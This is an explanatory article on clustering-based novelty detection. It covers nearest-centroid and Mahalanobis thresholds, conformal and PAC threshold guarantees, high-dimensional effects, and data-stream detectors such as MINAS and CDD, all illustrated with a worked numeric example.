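# Novelty detection by clustering, from distance thresholds to Bayesian models that add clusters

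## What is novelty detection, and why do it with clusters?

Novelty detection means deciding whether a new item is unlike the data used to build a model. The item can be an image, a sensor reading, a stretch of a heartbeat recording, or anything else a computer can represent by numbers. A novelty detector is built from a collection of ordinary items, with few or no examples of novel ones. It gives each new item a score, higher for stranger items, and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether the item is novel.

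Novelty detection differs from ordinary classification in that few or no novel examples are available for training. Engineers can collect some unusual items and train on them, but they can't collect a representative sample of the novel items that will turn up later. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that detectors trained with such examples can perform much better, but that the gain depends heavily on how the collected items relate to the ones the detector later meets.

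The practical motive for novelty detection goes back at least to the early 1990s, when neural networks were moving into industry. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) described the difficulty of demonstrating that a trained network would keep producing reliable outputs in routine use, and identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error. He investigated how the reliability of the outputs relates to the novelty of the inputs, using a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Training constrains a network's output only where there are training data. Far from those data, the network still produces an output, but the output alone doesn't reveal that it is an extrapolation. One should therefore expect outputs to become less reliable as inputs become more novel, so a novelty score can serve as a warning.

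Whether an input is novel depends on the training data, which may not cover everything the designers intended the system to handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. Both a Chinese sign and a rare European sign can be novel to the model. The Chinese sign is outside the conditions the vehicle was designed for, but the car is supposed to handle the European one, which the model may not have learned from the handful of training images.

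### A small example

Suppose there are 100 ordinary items, each with a single measurement, in two clusters (groups of items that lie close together). Cluster A has 60 items with mean 0, and cluster B has 40 items with mean 10. The mean of a cluster is called its centroid. Each cluster has a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around a mean, of 1.

If we pool the data, the overall mean is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The overall variance is the variance inside the clusters, 1, plus the variance of the centroids around the overall mean, 0.6 × 4² + 0.4 × 6² = 24. The total is 25, so the overall standard deviation is 5.

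A new item with the measurement 5 has no ordinary items near it. It lies 5 within-cluster standard deviations from the centroids of both A and B. But it lies only 0.2 overall standard deviations from the overall mean, because that mean falls in the gap between the clusters. An item at 0, the centre of the larger cluster, lies 0.8 overall standard deviations from the mean, so distance from the mean wrongly ranks it as more novel than the item at 5.

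The main reason to use clusters is that ordinary data often come in several kinds, and a single average may describe none of them. Clustering also needs no labels. Hodge and colleagues say that it has few settings to tune and that engineers can explain how it works in a safety argument. But they note that clustering methods often scale badly to large or high-dimensional data, are sensitive to noise, and tend to make assumptions about the shape of the data that may not hold.

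### Odd items, new classes and shifts

The item at 5 has at least three possible explanations, and one item isn't enough to tell which is right. It could be a one-off, such as a misreading of the instrument. It could be the first member of a class that the ordinary data lacked, in which case more items will follow near 5. Or the whole distribution may be moving, perhaps because the instrument is drifting, and the item is an extreme member of B as B moves down.

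A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data a model was fitted to and that of the data it now receives. It is a property of many items together, so it can happen even when no single item is unusual. For example, if every measurement in cluster A rises by 1, the cluster's centre moves from 0 to 1, which is still well inside A's old range.

Researchers have several words for the odd item itself and use them inconsistently, as *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) points out. In that survey's own scheme, if the normal data are horses, a zebra is an anomaly and a new breed of horse is a novelty. Yang and colleagues draw the lines elsewhere:

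- A *novelty* is an item that falls into none of the training categories. (The new breed would not qualify, if "horse" is the category.) The word carries no suggestion of error or fraud, and people often keep novel items to study or to train on.
- An *outlier* is an item markedly different from the rest of a dataset that the analyst already holds in full. There is no separate training stage.
- An *out-of-distribution (OOD) item* comes from a different distribution than the training data, which in benchmarks usually means from an unseen class. An OOD detector normally works beside a classifier and must not harm its accuracy on the known classes.

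The broad sense of novelty, an item unlike the data used to build the model, is the natural one for clustering. It covers both the zebra and the new breed, and we cannot tell from the distances between measurements which of the two has appeared.

Shifts can be defined more formally in terms of an input *x*, its label *y* (the class it belongs to) and their joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*). In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define a shift as any change in *p*(*x*, *y*) between training and use, and sort shifts by which part changes while another stays fixed. Their scheme has three kinds, and the arrival of a new class makes a fourth. In the table, the correct label is at first A for items below 5 and B for items above 5.

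| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | In the small example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the inputs (covariate shift) | *p*(*x*) | *p*(*y* given *x*) | The cluster means move from 0 and 10 to 1 and 9; items below 5 are still A |
| In the proportions of classes (prior probability shift) | *p*(*y*) | *p*(*x* given *y*) | A falls from 60% of items to 30%; both clusters stay where they are |
| In the relation of input to label (concept shift) | *p*(*y* given *x*) | *p*(*x*) | The measurements are as before, but items above 11 now count as A |
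| By a new class (semantic shift) | The set of labels | The old classes may stay as they were | A class C appears with mean 5 |

A camera system trained on daytime images and then used at night undergoes a covariate shift. During an epidemic, a larger share of patients has the disease but its symptoms stay the same, which is a shift in proportions, or prior probability shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues' definitions of these shifts depend on the direction of cause. Covariate shift arises where the input determines the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, while prior probability shift arises where the label determines the input, as a disease determines symptoms. They mention cases in which both factors change at once, but set them aside as rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve.

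Papers use the term "label shift" differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses it for changed proportions of classes, while Hodge and colleagues illustrate it with a new class. Yang and colleagues and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) call a new class a semantic shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the definition of concept shift fails where the old and new inputs do not overlap. In the example, no ordinary item measured 5, so the old data contain no relation between input and label at 5 to compare with the new one.

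### Two ways to form clusters

The name of the best-known clustering method, k-means, dates from 1967, when MacQueen, in *Some Methods for Classification and Analysis of Multivariate Observations*, described a procedure that comes down to three steps:

1. Choose the number of clusters, *k*, and take *k* items as the first centroids.
2. Assign the next item to the nearest centroid.
3. Move that centroid to the new mean of its group, and go back to step 2.

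If cluster B gains an item at 8, its centroid moves from 10 to (40 × 10 + 8)/41, or about 9.95. The version commonly used today assigns all the items first, then recomputes the centroids, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Both versions are meant to keep the sum of squared distances between items and their centroids small. In the example, that sum is 2,500 around the single overall mean and 100 around the two cluster means.

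k-means does not always find the best grouping. MacQueen's counterexample has items at the four corners of a rectangle slightly longer than it is wide. With *k* = 2 the better grouping pairs the corners that share a short side, but an unlucky order of arrival can leave the procedure stuck with the corners that share a long side.

A more basic problem for novelty detection is that k-means assigns every item to an existing cluster, so an item at 1,000 joins cluster B. MacQueen's own program addressed this with a distance *R* that the user supplied. An item farther than *R* from every centroid started a new cluster, and centroids that came too close to each other merged. With *R* = 4, the item at 5 would start its own cluster.

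A Gaussian mixture describes each cluster by a bell curve, with its own mean, spread and weight, where k-means has only a centroid. The density of the data at *x* is the weighted sum of the curves:

*p*(*x*) = 0.6 × N(*x*; 0, 1) + 0.4 × N(*x*; 10, 1)

Here N(*x*; *m*, *s*) is the height at *x* of a normal curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The usual fitting procedure alternates between calculating what share of each item belongs to each curve and recomputing every curve's weight, mean and spread from those shares. The density then serves as a novelty score, with low density meaning high novelty. In the example, the density is about 0.24 at 0 and about 0.0000015 at 5, lower by a factor of roughly 160,000. A single normal curve fitted to the pooled data gives 0.058 at 0 and 0.078 at 5, so the item in the gap gets the lower novelty score.

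The shares do not work as a novelty score. An item at 4 belongs 99.997% to A, although it lies 4 standard deviations from A's centroid. The shares must add up to one, so a high share means only that the other cluster is a much worse fit. The class probabilities of a typical neural classifier also add up to one, and Yang and colleagues describe how such classifiers can put items from unknown classes into a known class with high confidence.

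Density and distance can also mislead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors working on the internal features of a neural network wrongly equate being far away with being OOD. Even in one dimension, a genuine but extreme member of B might measure 14, and a detector would call it novel. A member of an unseen class might also measure 10, and its distance to the centroids would not reveal that it is novel. How much this matters depends on whether the measurements separate the new class from the old ones, which no detector can guarantee in advance.

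### Measuring a detector

The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary items that a detector wrongly marks as novel. If both clusters in the example follow bell curves, a threshold of 2 standard deviations from the nearest centroid gives a false-alarm rate of about 4.6%, and a threshold of 3 gives about 0.27%. Either catches the item at 5. The lower threshold would also catch a novel item at 2.5, and the price is some seventeen times as many false alarms. (How to choose the threshold is a problem in itself.)

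Researchers often compare detectors by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of novel items detected against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random novel item gets a higher novelty score than a random ordinary one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. A typical benchmark leaves some classes out of training. With MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the experimenter might train on six of the digits and treat the other four as novel.

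Suppose all the novel items in the small example measure 5. Distance to the nearest centroid then has an AUROC of almost exactly 100%. Distance to the overall mean, 4, has an AUROC below 0.1%, far worse than the 50% expected by chance, because nearly every ordinary item is farther from the mean than the novel items are.

A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare novel items are. If one item in 10,000 is novel, a false-alarm rate of 0.27% means about 27 false alarms for each novel item. The meaning of a published error rate also depends on which class counts as positive. Yang and colleagues count ordinary items as positives, so their "false positive rate" is the share of novel items mistaken for ordinary ones.

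Cluster-based detectors fall into three families. The simplest flags an item as novel when its distance to the nearest cluster exceeds a threshold. Self-organising maps, a type of neural network, spread a grid of units over the data, and the units compute their distances to each input in parallel. Bayesian non-parametric models, of which the Dirichlet process mixture is the standard example, give each new item some probability of belonging to a cluster that has not yet appeared.

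## When is an item too far from the known clusters?

A distance-based detector first fits clusters to the ordinary data, usually with k-means. It then takes three steps for each new item:

1. Compute the distance from the item to every centroid.
2. Take the smallest of these distances as the novelty score.
3. Flag the item as novel if the score is above a threshold.

This is the nearest-centroid rule. Particle physicists use it to look for unusual collisions: *MLAnalysis* (2023) presents software that clusters ordinary "background" events and picks out events far from all the centroids. MacQueen's program used the same test, with his distance *R*, to decide when to start a new cluster. (DP-means, a later variant of k-means, derives that distance from a Bayesian model.)

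The rule works only if the number of clusters, *k*, suits the data. With *k* = 1 in the small example, the only centroid is the overall mean, which is 1 away from the item at 5 but about 4 or 6 away from ordinary items. Any threshold low enough to flag the item at 5 would also flag almost all the ordinary items. With *k* = 2, the item is 5 away from both centroids, and a threshold of 3 flags it.

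Too many clusters also cause trouble. With *k* = 3, the best k-means solution splits cluster A in half, with centroids near −0.8 and 0.8. An item at 0, where the ordinary data are densest, then scores 0.8, the same as an item at 1.6. *What's Anomalous in LHC Jets?* (2022) describes this problem and suggests averaging the distances to the five nearest centroids instead of taking the smallest. This makes sense when there are many centroids, and the paper's test used 100.

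k-means can also spend a centroid on a stray item. Suppose the ordinary data accidentally include one misreading at 30. Giving it a centroid of its own lowers the sum of squared distances by about 390, while cutting A in half lowers it by only about 38. So with *k* = 3 the misreading becomes a cluster, and later items near 30 will pass as ordinary. One safeguard is a test that O'Reilly's *Clustering-Based Approaches*, a textbook section, lists beside the distance rule: treat every member of a small or sparse cluster as an outlier. *Anomaly Detection using Principles of Human Perception* (2021) gives the general reason for such faults, which is that k-means finds outliers only as a by-product of clustering and nothing in it optimises their detection.

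### Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance

Standard k-means uses Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. For an item *x* and a centroid *c* with several features, it is

*d*(*x*, *c*) = √( Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ)² )

A single threshold on Euclidean distance to the nearest cluster centre treats all features and directions alike, which suits round clusters of similar size. The distance also depends on the units. If an engineer records one length in millimetres instead of metres, differences in that feature become a thousand times larger and dominate the distance.

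Mahalanobis distance, which dates from 1936, corrects for the cluster's own spread:

*D*(*x*, *c*) = √( (*x* − *c*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *c*) )

Here *S* is the cluster's covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features. With a single feature, *D* is the number of standard deviations between the item and the centroid. *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control* (2016) notes that *D* stays the same under any invertible linear change of the features, so the choice of units doesn't affect it.

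Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances differ most when features are correlated. Suppose a cluster is centred at (0, 0) and its two features, such as height and arm length in suitable units, have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The items (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of about 2.8 from the centre. The first follows the usual pattern and has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1, while the second, tall with short arms, has one of about 8.9.

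*Statistical analysis of periodic data in neuroscience* (2021) suggests a Mahalanobis distance of about 3 as a reasonable cut-off for outliers, and warns that common functions in R and Matlab return *D*² rather than *D*. Extreme items in the training data can also go undetected because they inflate the covariance matrix *S*, which shrinks their own distances. To guard against this, *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) uses the minimum covariance determinant, which estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly packed subset of the items.

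### One threshold or one per cluster

A single Euclidean threshold works in the small example because A and B have the same spread. Suppose B has a standard deviation of 3. A global threshold of 3 would still flag 0.27% of A's items, but about 32% of B's. Setting each cluster's threshold at 3 of its own standard deviations, which is 3 for A and 9 for B, makes both false-alarm rates about 0.27%. The item at 5 is no longer novel, since it lies only 1.7 of B's standard deviations from B's centroid. That seems right, because a cluster that wide would produce such items fairly often.

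*CADeSH* (2023), a system for spotting malicious activity in smart homes, sets a separate threshold for each k-means cluster. It assigns held-out data, which it assumes to be harmless, to the nearest cluster and uses a high percentile of the distances in each cluster, such as the 95th or 99th, as the threshold. But each threshold is then based on less data. If 40 held-out items fall in cluster B, the 99th percentile of their distances depends almost entirely on the one or two farthest.

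### Three ways to set the threshold

The percentile method needs no assumption about the shape of the clusters. For a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold is the distance that 1% of ordinary items exceed. These items should be held out from the clustering, because k-means places its centroids to keep the training items' distances small, so new ordinary items tend to lie slightly farther away.

A common shortcut is to set the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the distances, as *A Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection Framework in Life Insurance Contracts* (2024) describes. But distances can't be negative, so they don't follow a bell curve even when the measurements do. In the small example, they average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.60, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is 2.6. About 0.9% of ordinary items lie beyond that, nearly seven times the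 0.135% expected if the distances followed a bell curve.

If a cluster is Gaussian and has *d* features, the squared Mahalanobis distance *D*² of its members follows a chi-squared distribution with *d* degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of *d* independent squared standard normal variables. This distribution gives the threshold for any chosen false-alarm rate. A threshold of *D* = 3 flags 0.27% of ordinary items with one feature, 1.1% with two, and 53% with ten. Keeping the rate at 0.27% with ten features requires a threshold of about 5.2.

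The chi-squared result assumes that the true mean and covariance are known. With 50 features and a covariance estimated from 100 items, the squared distance of a new ordinary item averages about 104 instead of 50, and a threshold meant to flag 0.27% of ordinary items flags roughly three quarters of them. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) addresses this with simulation. The procedure draws an artificial training set from the fitted model, estimates the covariance again from that set, and scores one new artificial item. Repeating this many times shows the distribution of scores for ordinary items when the covariance is estimated.

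**Conformal p-values.** Conformal calibration gives a guaranteed false-alarm rate without assuming that the clusters are Gaussian. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard version. One splits the ordinary items into a training set and a calibration set, fits the clusters to the training set alone, and scores the *n* calibration items. The p-value of a new item is then

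*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

and the detector flags the item if *p* is at most some level *t*, such as 0.01. The guarantee is that an ordinary item has a probability of at most *t* of being flagged. It requires exchangeability, the assumption that the order in which the data arrived carries no information. If the new item is ordinary, its score is then equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. Measurements from a drifting instrument violate this assumption, as do most time series.

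The guarantee holds for any clustering, including a bad one. With *k* = 1 in the small example, the false-alarm rate is still at most *t*, but the item at 5 gets a p-value close to 1.

Small calibration sets make the p-values coarse. If we split the 100 ordinary items evenly, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%. The item at 5 gets that value, and so would an item at 1,000. To flag anything at a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, we would need at least 370 calibration items.

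The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, while a user normally has just one, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) note in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. For a particular set of *n* items and a target rate *t*, the actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and *n* + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (*n* + 1)*t* rounded down. With 100 calibration items and a target of 10%, there is a real chance that the actual rate exceeds 15%. With 1,600 items and the same target, it is very unlikely to exceed 12%, but with a target of 1% it could still exceed 1.5%.

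Bates and colleagues therefore propose raising the p-values so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, they are valid for the user's own calibration set. With 1,000 calibration items, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. As a result, the detector catches fewer novel items.

### When novel items are rare

When novel items are rare, most alarms are false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If 100 items in a million are novel, a threshold of 3 standard deviations produces about 2,700 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones, so at most 3.6% of alarms are correct.

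How much a higher threshold helps depends on whether the clusters stay bell-shaped far out in their tails, and 100 ordinary items are too few to check this. If the clusters do stay bell-shaped, a threshold of 4.5 standard deviations would produce only about 7 false alarms per million ordinary items and still catch items at 5. But if just one ordinary item in 1,000 is an extreme reading that the bell curve doesn't predict, there will be about 1,000 false alarms per million.

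The alternative is to control the share of alarms that are false. The expected value of this share is called the false discovery rate, and the usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the p-values of all *m* items from lowest to highest, finds the largest *j* for which the *j*-th p-value is at most *j*/*m* times the chosen limit on the rate, and flags the first *j* items. Conformal p-values depend on one another because they all use the same calibration set, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the rate with them. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate this approach on the public Shuttle dataset, with 1,000 calibration items and a limit of 20%. The detector found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

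The novel items in that demonstration were more common than one in 10,000. To flag the 100 novel items among a million while accepting that 10% of flags are false alarms, the procedure needs p-values of around 0.00001, and hence about 100,000 calibration items. As *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) stresses, the false discovery rate is an average, so the share of false alarms in any one batch can be higher.

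### Guaranteeing that novel items are caught

All of these methods control false alarms, but none of them estimates what share of novel items the detector will miss, which often matters more for safety. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018), from Thomas Dietterich's group at Oregon State University, chooses the threshold to catch a stated share of the items from new classes, such as 95%. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with high probability, the share caught is at most slightly below the target.

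Nobody has labelled examples of the novel items, so the method uses a second, unlabelled dataset that contains some of them. For a self-driving car, *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, an interview with Creighton (2018), suggests using data from cars on highways around the world. In the paper's own example, biologists collect insects from fresh water and know roughly what percentage will belong to species that the classifier hasn't learned.

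Let *r* be the share of novel items in the mixed dataset, and let *F*(*s*) be the share of items with a score of at most *s*. Then

*F*_mixed(*s*) = (1 − *r*) *F*_ordinary(*s*) + *r* *F*_novel(*s*)

We can measure the first two *F*s, so if we know *r* we can solve for the third:

*F*_novel(*s*) = ( *F*_mixed(*s*) − (1 − *r*) *F*_ordinary(*s*) ) / *r*

To catch 95% of novel items, the method takes the largest threshold at which this estimate is no more than 5%.

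Suppose 10% of the mixed data in the small example come from a new class C with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. We find that 99.73% of the clean items are within 3 of a centroid, but only 90.21% of the mixed items are. By the formula, a threshold of 3 misses (0.9021 − 0.9 × 0.9973)/0.1, or about 4.5%, of the novel items. We can calculate this without identifying any of them.

The result is very sensitive to *r*. For this example, the table shows the effect of supplying a figure other than the true share of 10%, assuming unlimited data and a target of 95%.

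| Share supplied | Threshold chosen | Novel items caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 | 48% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 3.0 | 95% | 0.24% |
| 20% | 0.13 | Nearly 100% | 90% |

The guarantee no longer holds if the share of novel items is underestimated. Overestimating the share preserves the guarantee, as long as novel items tend to score higher than ordinary ones, but can cause so many false alarms that the detector is useless. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of overestimation on six standard datasets in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, an extended version of the work. Overestimating the share by one percentage point or less increased the proportion of novel items caught by at most 4.7 points and the false-alarm rate by up to 24.6 points.

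The data alone can't determine *r*. A mixture with 10% novel items can also be described as one with 20% novel items, half of which look exactly like ordinary ones. The usual solution is to estimate the smallest share of novel items that fits the data. Liu and colleagues tried five such estimators with their threshold and got usable results on the larger datasets, though one of the five consistently overestimated the share. These estimates carry no guarantee, which would require an expert to supply an upper bound on *r* from outside knowledge.

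The guarantee also needs a lot of data. If the clean and mixed datasets have *n* items each, the theorem requires

*n* > ½ ln( 2 / (1 − √(1 − δ)) ) × (1/ε)² × ( (2 − *r*)/*r* )²

where ε is the permitted shortfall from the target and δ is the probability of a larger one. With both set at 5% and a novel share of 10%, this comes to about 315,000 items in each dataset. With a share of 1% it is about 35 million, and with 100 novel items in a million it is about 350 billion.

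In practice, the requirement is looser than this. Liu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with a target of catching 98% of novel items. It caught 97.5% with 10,000 items in each dataset and a novel share of 10%, but only 71% with 100 items and a share of 1%.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms, which depend on how well the scores separate novel items from ordinary ones. In the 2022 experiments, with a target of 95%, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.06% to 85%. The scores came from an isolation forest, which rates an item by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest, but the method works with any novelty score, including distance to a centroid. The guarantee also assumes that future novel items come from the same distribution as those in the mixed data, so it would not cover a different new class that appears a year later. Liu and colleagues say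 it makes no sense against an adversary who chooses the novel items.

### What happens with many features

The small example has one feature, but many real datasets have hundreds. For instance, researchers often apply Mahalanobis distance to the internal features of a neural network, which commonly number 768.

Suppose an ordinary item has 768 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of 768 squared deviations, which averages 768 and has a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or about 39. Shifting one feature by 5 standard deviations adds about 25 to the squared distance on average, which is less than the standard deviation of 39 between ordinary items. A threshold of about 881 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.27% but catches only 1.7% of the shifted items.

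A detector could still catch 64% of the shifted items by checking each feature separately and flagging an item if any feature is more than 4.64 standard deviations from its mean. That threshold also gives an overall false-alarm rate of about 0.27%. But if every feature shifts by half a standard deviation, the squared distance rises by 192, nearly five of its standard deviations. Mahalanobis distance detects that change easily, while the feature-by-feature check would mostly miss it.

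*Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* proves that, for Gaussian data, the chance that a chi-squared test on the squared distance detects a shift depends only on the shift's total size, not on how it is spread over the features. The paper's example has 50 independent features and a shift that adds 8 to the expected squared distance. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a test that combines separate p-values for the features detects the shift 36% of the time when it is all in one feature and 10% of the time when it is spread evenly. The chi-squared test would detect it about 20% of the time in both cases. The better choice therefore depends on what kind of novelty one expects, which a novelty detector's designers often don't know.

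High dimension also changes where ordinary items lie. *CFOF* (2019) explains that distances from the mean grow with the square root of the number of features while their variance stays roughly constant, so the data lie close to the surface of a sphere. With 768 features, nearly all ordinary items are at a distance of 25 to 30 from the centroid. An item exactly at the centroid would therefore be extraordinary, but its novelty score would be zero. The typicality test in *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* handles this by flagging items whose probability under the model is either unusually high or unusually low.

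The covariance matrix also becomes hard to estimate when items have many features. For 768 features it has 295,296 separate entries, and with 768 or fewer training items it has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance isn't defined. *DOD* (2025) describes how classical distance measures fail when features far outnumber items, as in gene-expression data. Adding a small constant to the variances or ignoring the correlations restores the inverse, but the distances then depend on that choice as well as on the data.

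## When do unexplained items amount to a new cluster?

A distance threshold can flag the item at 5, but only later items can show whether it was a misreading or the first member of a new class C with mean 5.

This question comes up mostly with data streams, in which items such as network packets or sensor readings keep arriving. A detector can't store an endless stream, and people can't label much of it. The detector therefore usually keeps items that fit no known cluster in a temporary buffer. At intervals, it clusters the buffer's contents and checks each group it finds. Broadly, a group counts as a new cluster if it is large enough, tight enough and far enough from the known clusters.

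*Detecting Novel Concepts in Data Streams* (Gaudreault, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Ottawa, reviews more than 150 papers on the subject. Three of the most influential detectors in the review, OLINDDA, ECSMiner and MINAS, collect unexplained items in a buffer but test them differently.

### How MINAS finds new classes

Early work mostly sorted items into "normal" and "novel". Faria, Gama and Carvalho (2013), in *Novelty detection algorithm for data streams multi-class problems*, argued that this is too narrow for streams, where new classes can appear at any time and "novel" may cover several of them. The fuller account of their algorithm is by de Faria, de Leon Ferreira Carvalho and Gama (2016), in *MINAS*. It works as follows:

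1. Split the labelled training data by class and cluster each class separately. This gives several micro-clusters per class, each a compact summary of nearby items with a centre and a radius.
2. For each new item, find the nearest micro-cluster. If the item is within its radius, assign the item to that class. Otherwise, mark the item as unknown and put it in the buffer.
3. When the buffer holds a set number of items, cluster them.
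4. Accept a group if it has enough members and a positive silhouette coefficient. This coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and is positive when items are closer to their own group than to the nearest other one.
5. Measure the distance from the group's centre to the nearest micro-cluster. If it is below a threshold, treat the group as an extension of that micro-cluster's class. If not, treat it as a "novelty pattern", a possible new class.
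6. Add the group to the model, so that later items of the same kind no longer count as unknown.

Suppose A and B have one micro-cluster each, with a radius of 3, and the threshold in step 5 is 4. Most members of class C measure between 3 and 7, so they go into the buffer. They form a group centred near 5. Because this is 5 away from both known centres, more than the threshold, MINAS reports a novelty pattern. A group centred at 3.5 would become an extension of A.

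The threshold in step 5 is a guess about how far a known class can spread or move. If a fault suddenly made members of B measure 5 instead of 10, MINAS would report a new class. It can also split one new class into several novelty patterns. The variant MINAS-AL therefore has a person label the centres of new micro-clusters.

MINAS also discards items that have been in the buffer too long, and moves micro-clusters that have matched no recent items into a separate memory. If an old class returns, MINAS can restore it from that memory instead of reporting a new class.

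### The tests in OLINDDA and ECSMiner

OLINDDA, from 2007, models a single normal class with k-means. To judge whether a buffered group is tight enough, it compares the average distance of the members from their centroid with the same average in the known clusters. A tight group has a low average. (Gaudreault gives the comparison the other way round, which would favour scattered groups.)

OLINDDA then measures the distance from the group to the centre of the whole model. If the group is nearer to that centre than the farthest known cluster is, OLINDDA treats it as drift in the normal data, and otherwise as novel. In the small example, OLINDDA would wrongly absorb class C into the normal data, because the group at 5 is only 1 away from the overall centre at 4, while cluster B is 6 away. MINAS avoids this because it measures distance to the nearest micro-cluster.

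ECSMiner, the most cited detector in the review, scores each buffered item by its neighbours. Let *D*_buffer be the average distance from the item to its *q* nearest neighbours in the buffer, and *D*_known the average distance to its *q* nearest neighbours in the closest known class. The score is

(*D*_known − *D*_buffer) / max(*D*_known, *D*_buffer)

and ECSMiner declares a new class when more than *q* items have positive scores. With *q* = 5, an item at 5 is about 3.2 from its nearest neighbours in A. If its neighbours in the buffer are 0.4 away on average, its score is about 0.88. A lone misreading at 30 is about 18 from its nearest neighbours in B but 25 from the buffered items around 5, so its score is about −0.26.

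ECSMiner assumes that the true labels arrive after a delay, which is unrealistic for much network or sensor data. Gaudreault also points out that ECSMiner doesn't distinguish a known class that has moved from a new class.

### Delay and false clusters

A larger minimum group size gives fewer false clusters but a longer wait to detect real ones. Suppose a detector requires 20 items and class C supplies 1% of the stream. On average, 2,000 items must arrive before C has supplied 20. The wait varies by chance, and about 95% of the time it will be between 1,200 and 3,000 items.

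Ordinary items from the edges of the known clusters also collect in the buffer. With a threshold of 3 standard deviations, 0.135% of cluster A's items fall above the upper limit, so 5,000 ordinary items leave about four of cluster A's items in the buffer. These four lie close together just above the limit and can look like a small cluster. The table assumes bell-shaped clusters and a buffer that discards items once 5,000 more have arrived.

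| Minimum group size | Average wait for class C | Chance that the buffer holds a false group just above A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 items | 38% |
| 10 | 1,000 items | 0.9% |
| 20 | 2,000 items | Less than one in a million |

The threshold for flagging items matters as much as the group size. At 2 standard deviations, 20 ordinary items would collect above A after about 1,500 arrivals, before 20 had arrived from C. A distance test like the one in MINAS provides some protection, because it would treat a group centred so close to A as an extension of A.

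With forgetting, a new class can be too rare to detect. If C supplied one item in 10,000, the buffer would contain half a member of C on average, and a group of 20 would never form. Without forgetting, collecting 20 members of C would take about 200,000 items, by which time well over 100 ordinary items would have accumulated above A.

These figures also depend on items arriving independently. If all of C's items arrive in one burst, the wait is only 20 items. But a stuck sensor that repeats the same wrong reading 20 times also produces a large, tight group far from the known clusters, and no test on the measurements alone can reject it.

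### Updating clusters without a buffer

A detector can also judge each item as it arrives and use the ordinary ones to keep its clusters up to date. CDD, short for cluster drift detection, takes this approach. Mendelson and Lerner, in *Online Cluster Drift Detection for Novelty Detection in Data Streams* (2020), recommend fitting the initial clusters with a Gaussian mixture. CDD then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from each new item to every cluster, which in this setting goes by the name of Hotelling's *T*² statistic. The item is novel if, for every cluster,

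*T*² > *P*(*M*² − 1) / (*M*(*M* − *P*)) × *F*

Here *P* is the number of features and *M* is the number of items in the cluster. *F* is the value that a variable with an F distribution, with *P* and *M* − *P* degrees of freedom, exceeds with probability α, which is 5% by default. Unlike the chi-squared threshold, this one allows for error in the estimated mean and covariance. For cluster A, which has 60 items, it is 2.02 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 if the mean and spread were known exactly.

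CDD assigns each remaining item to its nearest cluster, and recomputes that cluster's mean and covariance once the cluster has grown by 10%. If B gains four items with an average of 9, its mean moves from 10 to about 9.91. Mendelson and Lerner chose this delay because updating after every item would let one wrong decision lead to another, while updating very rarely would leave the clusters out of date. CDD also merges two clusters when a statistical test finds no difference between their means.

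CDD updates a cluster only with items it has accepted, and these are less spread out than the cluster as a whole. For a large bell-shaped cluster with one feature, their variance is about 24% lower than the full cluster's. Each update therefore shrinks the estimated spread slightly, so the false-alarm rate would climb from 5% to about 18% before levelling off, even if the data never changed.

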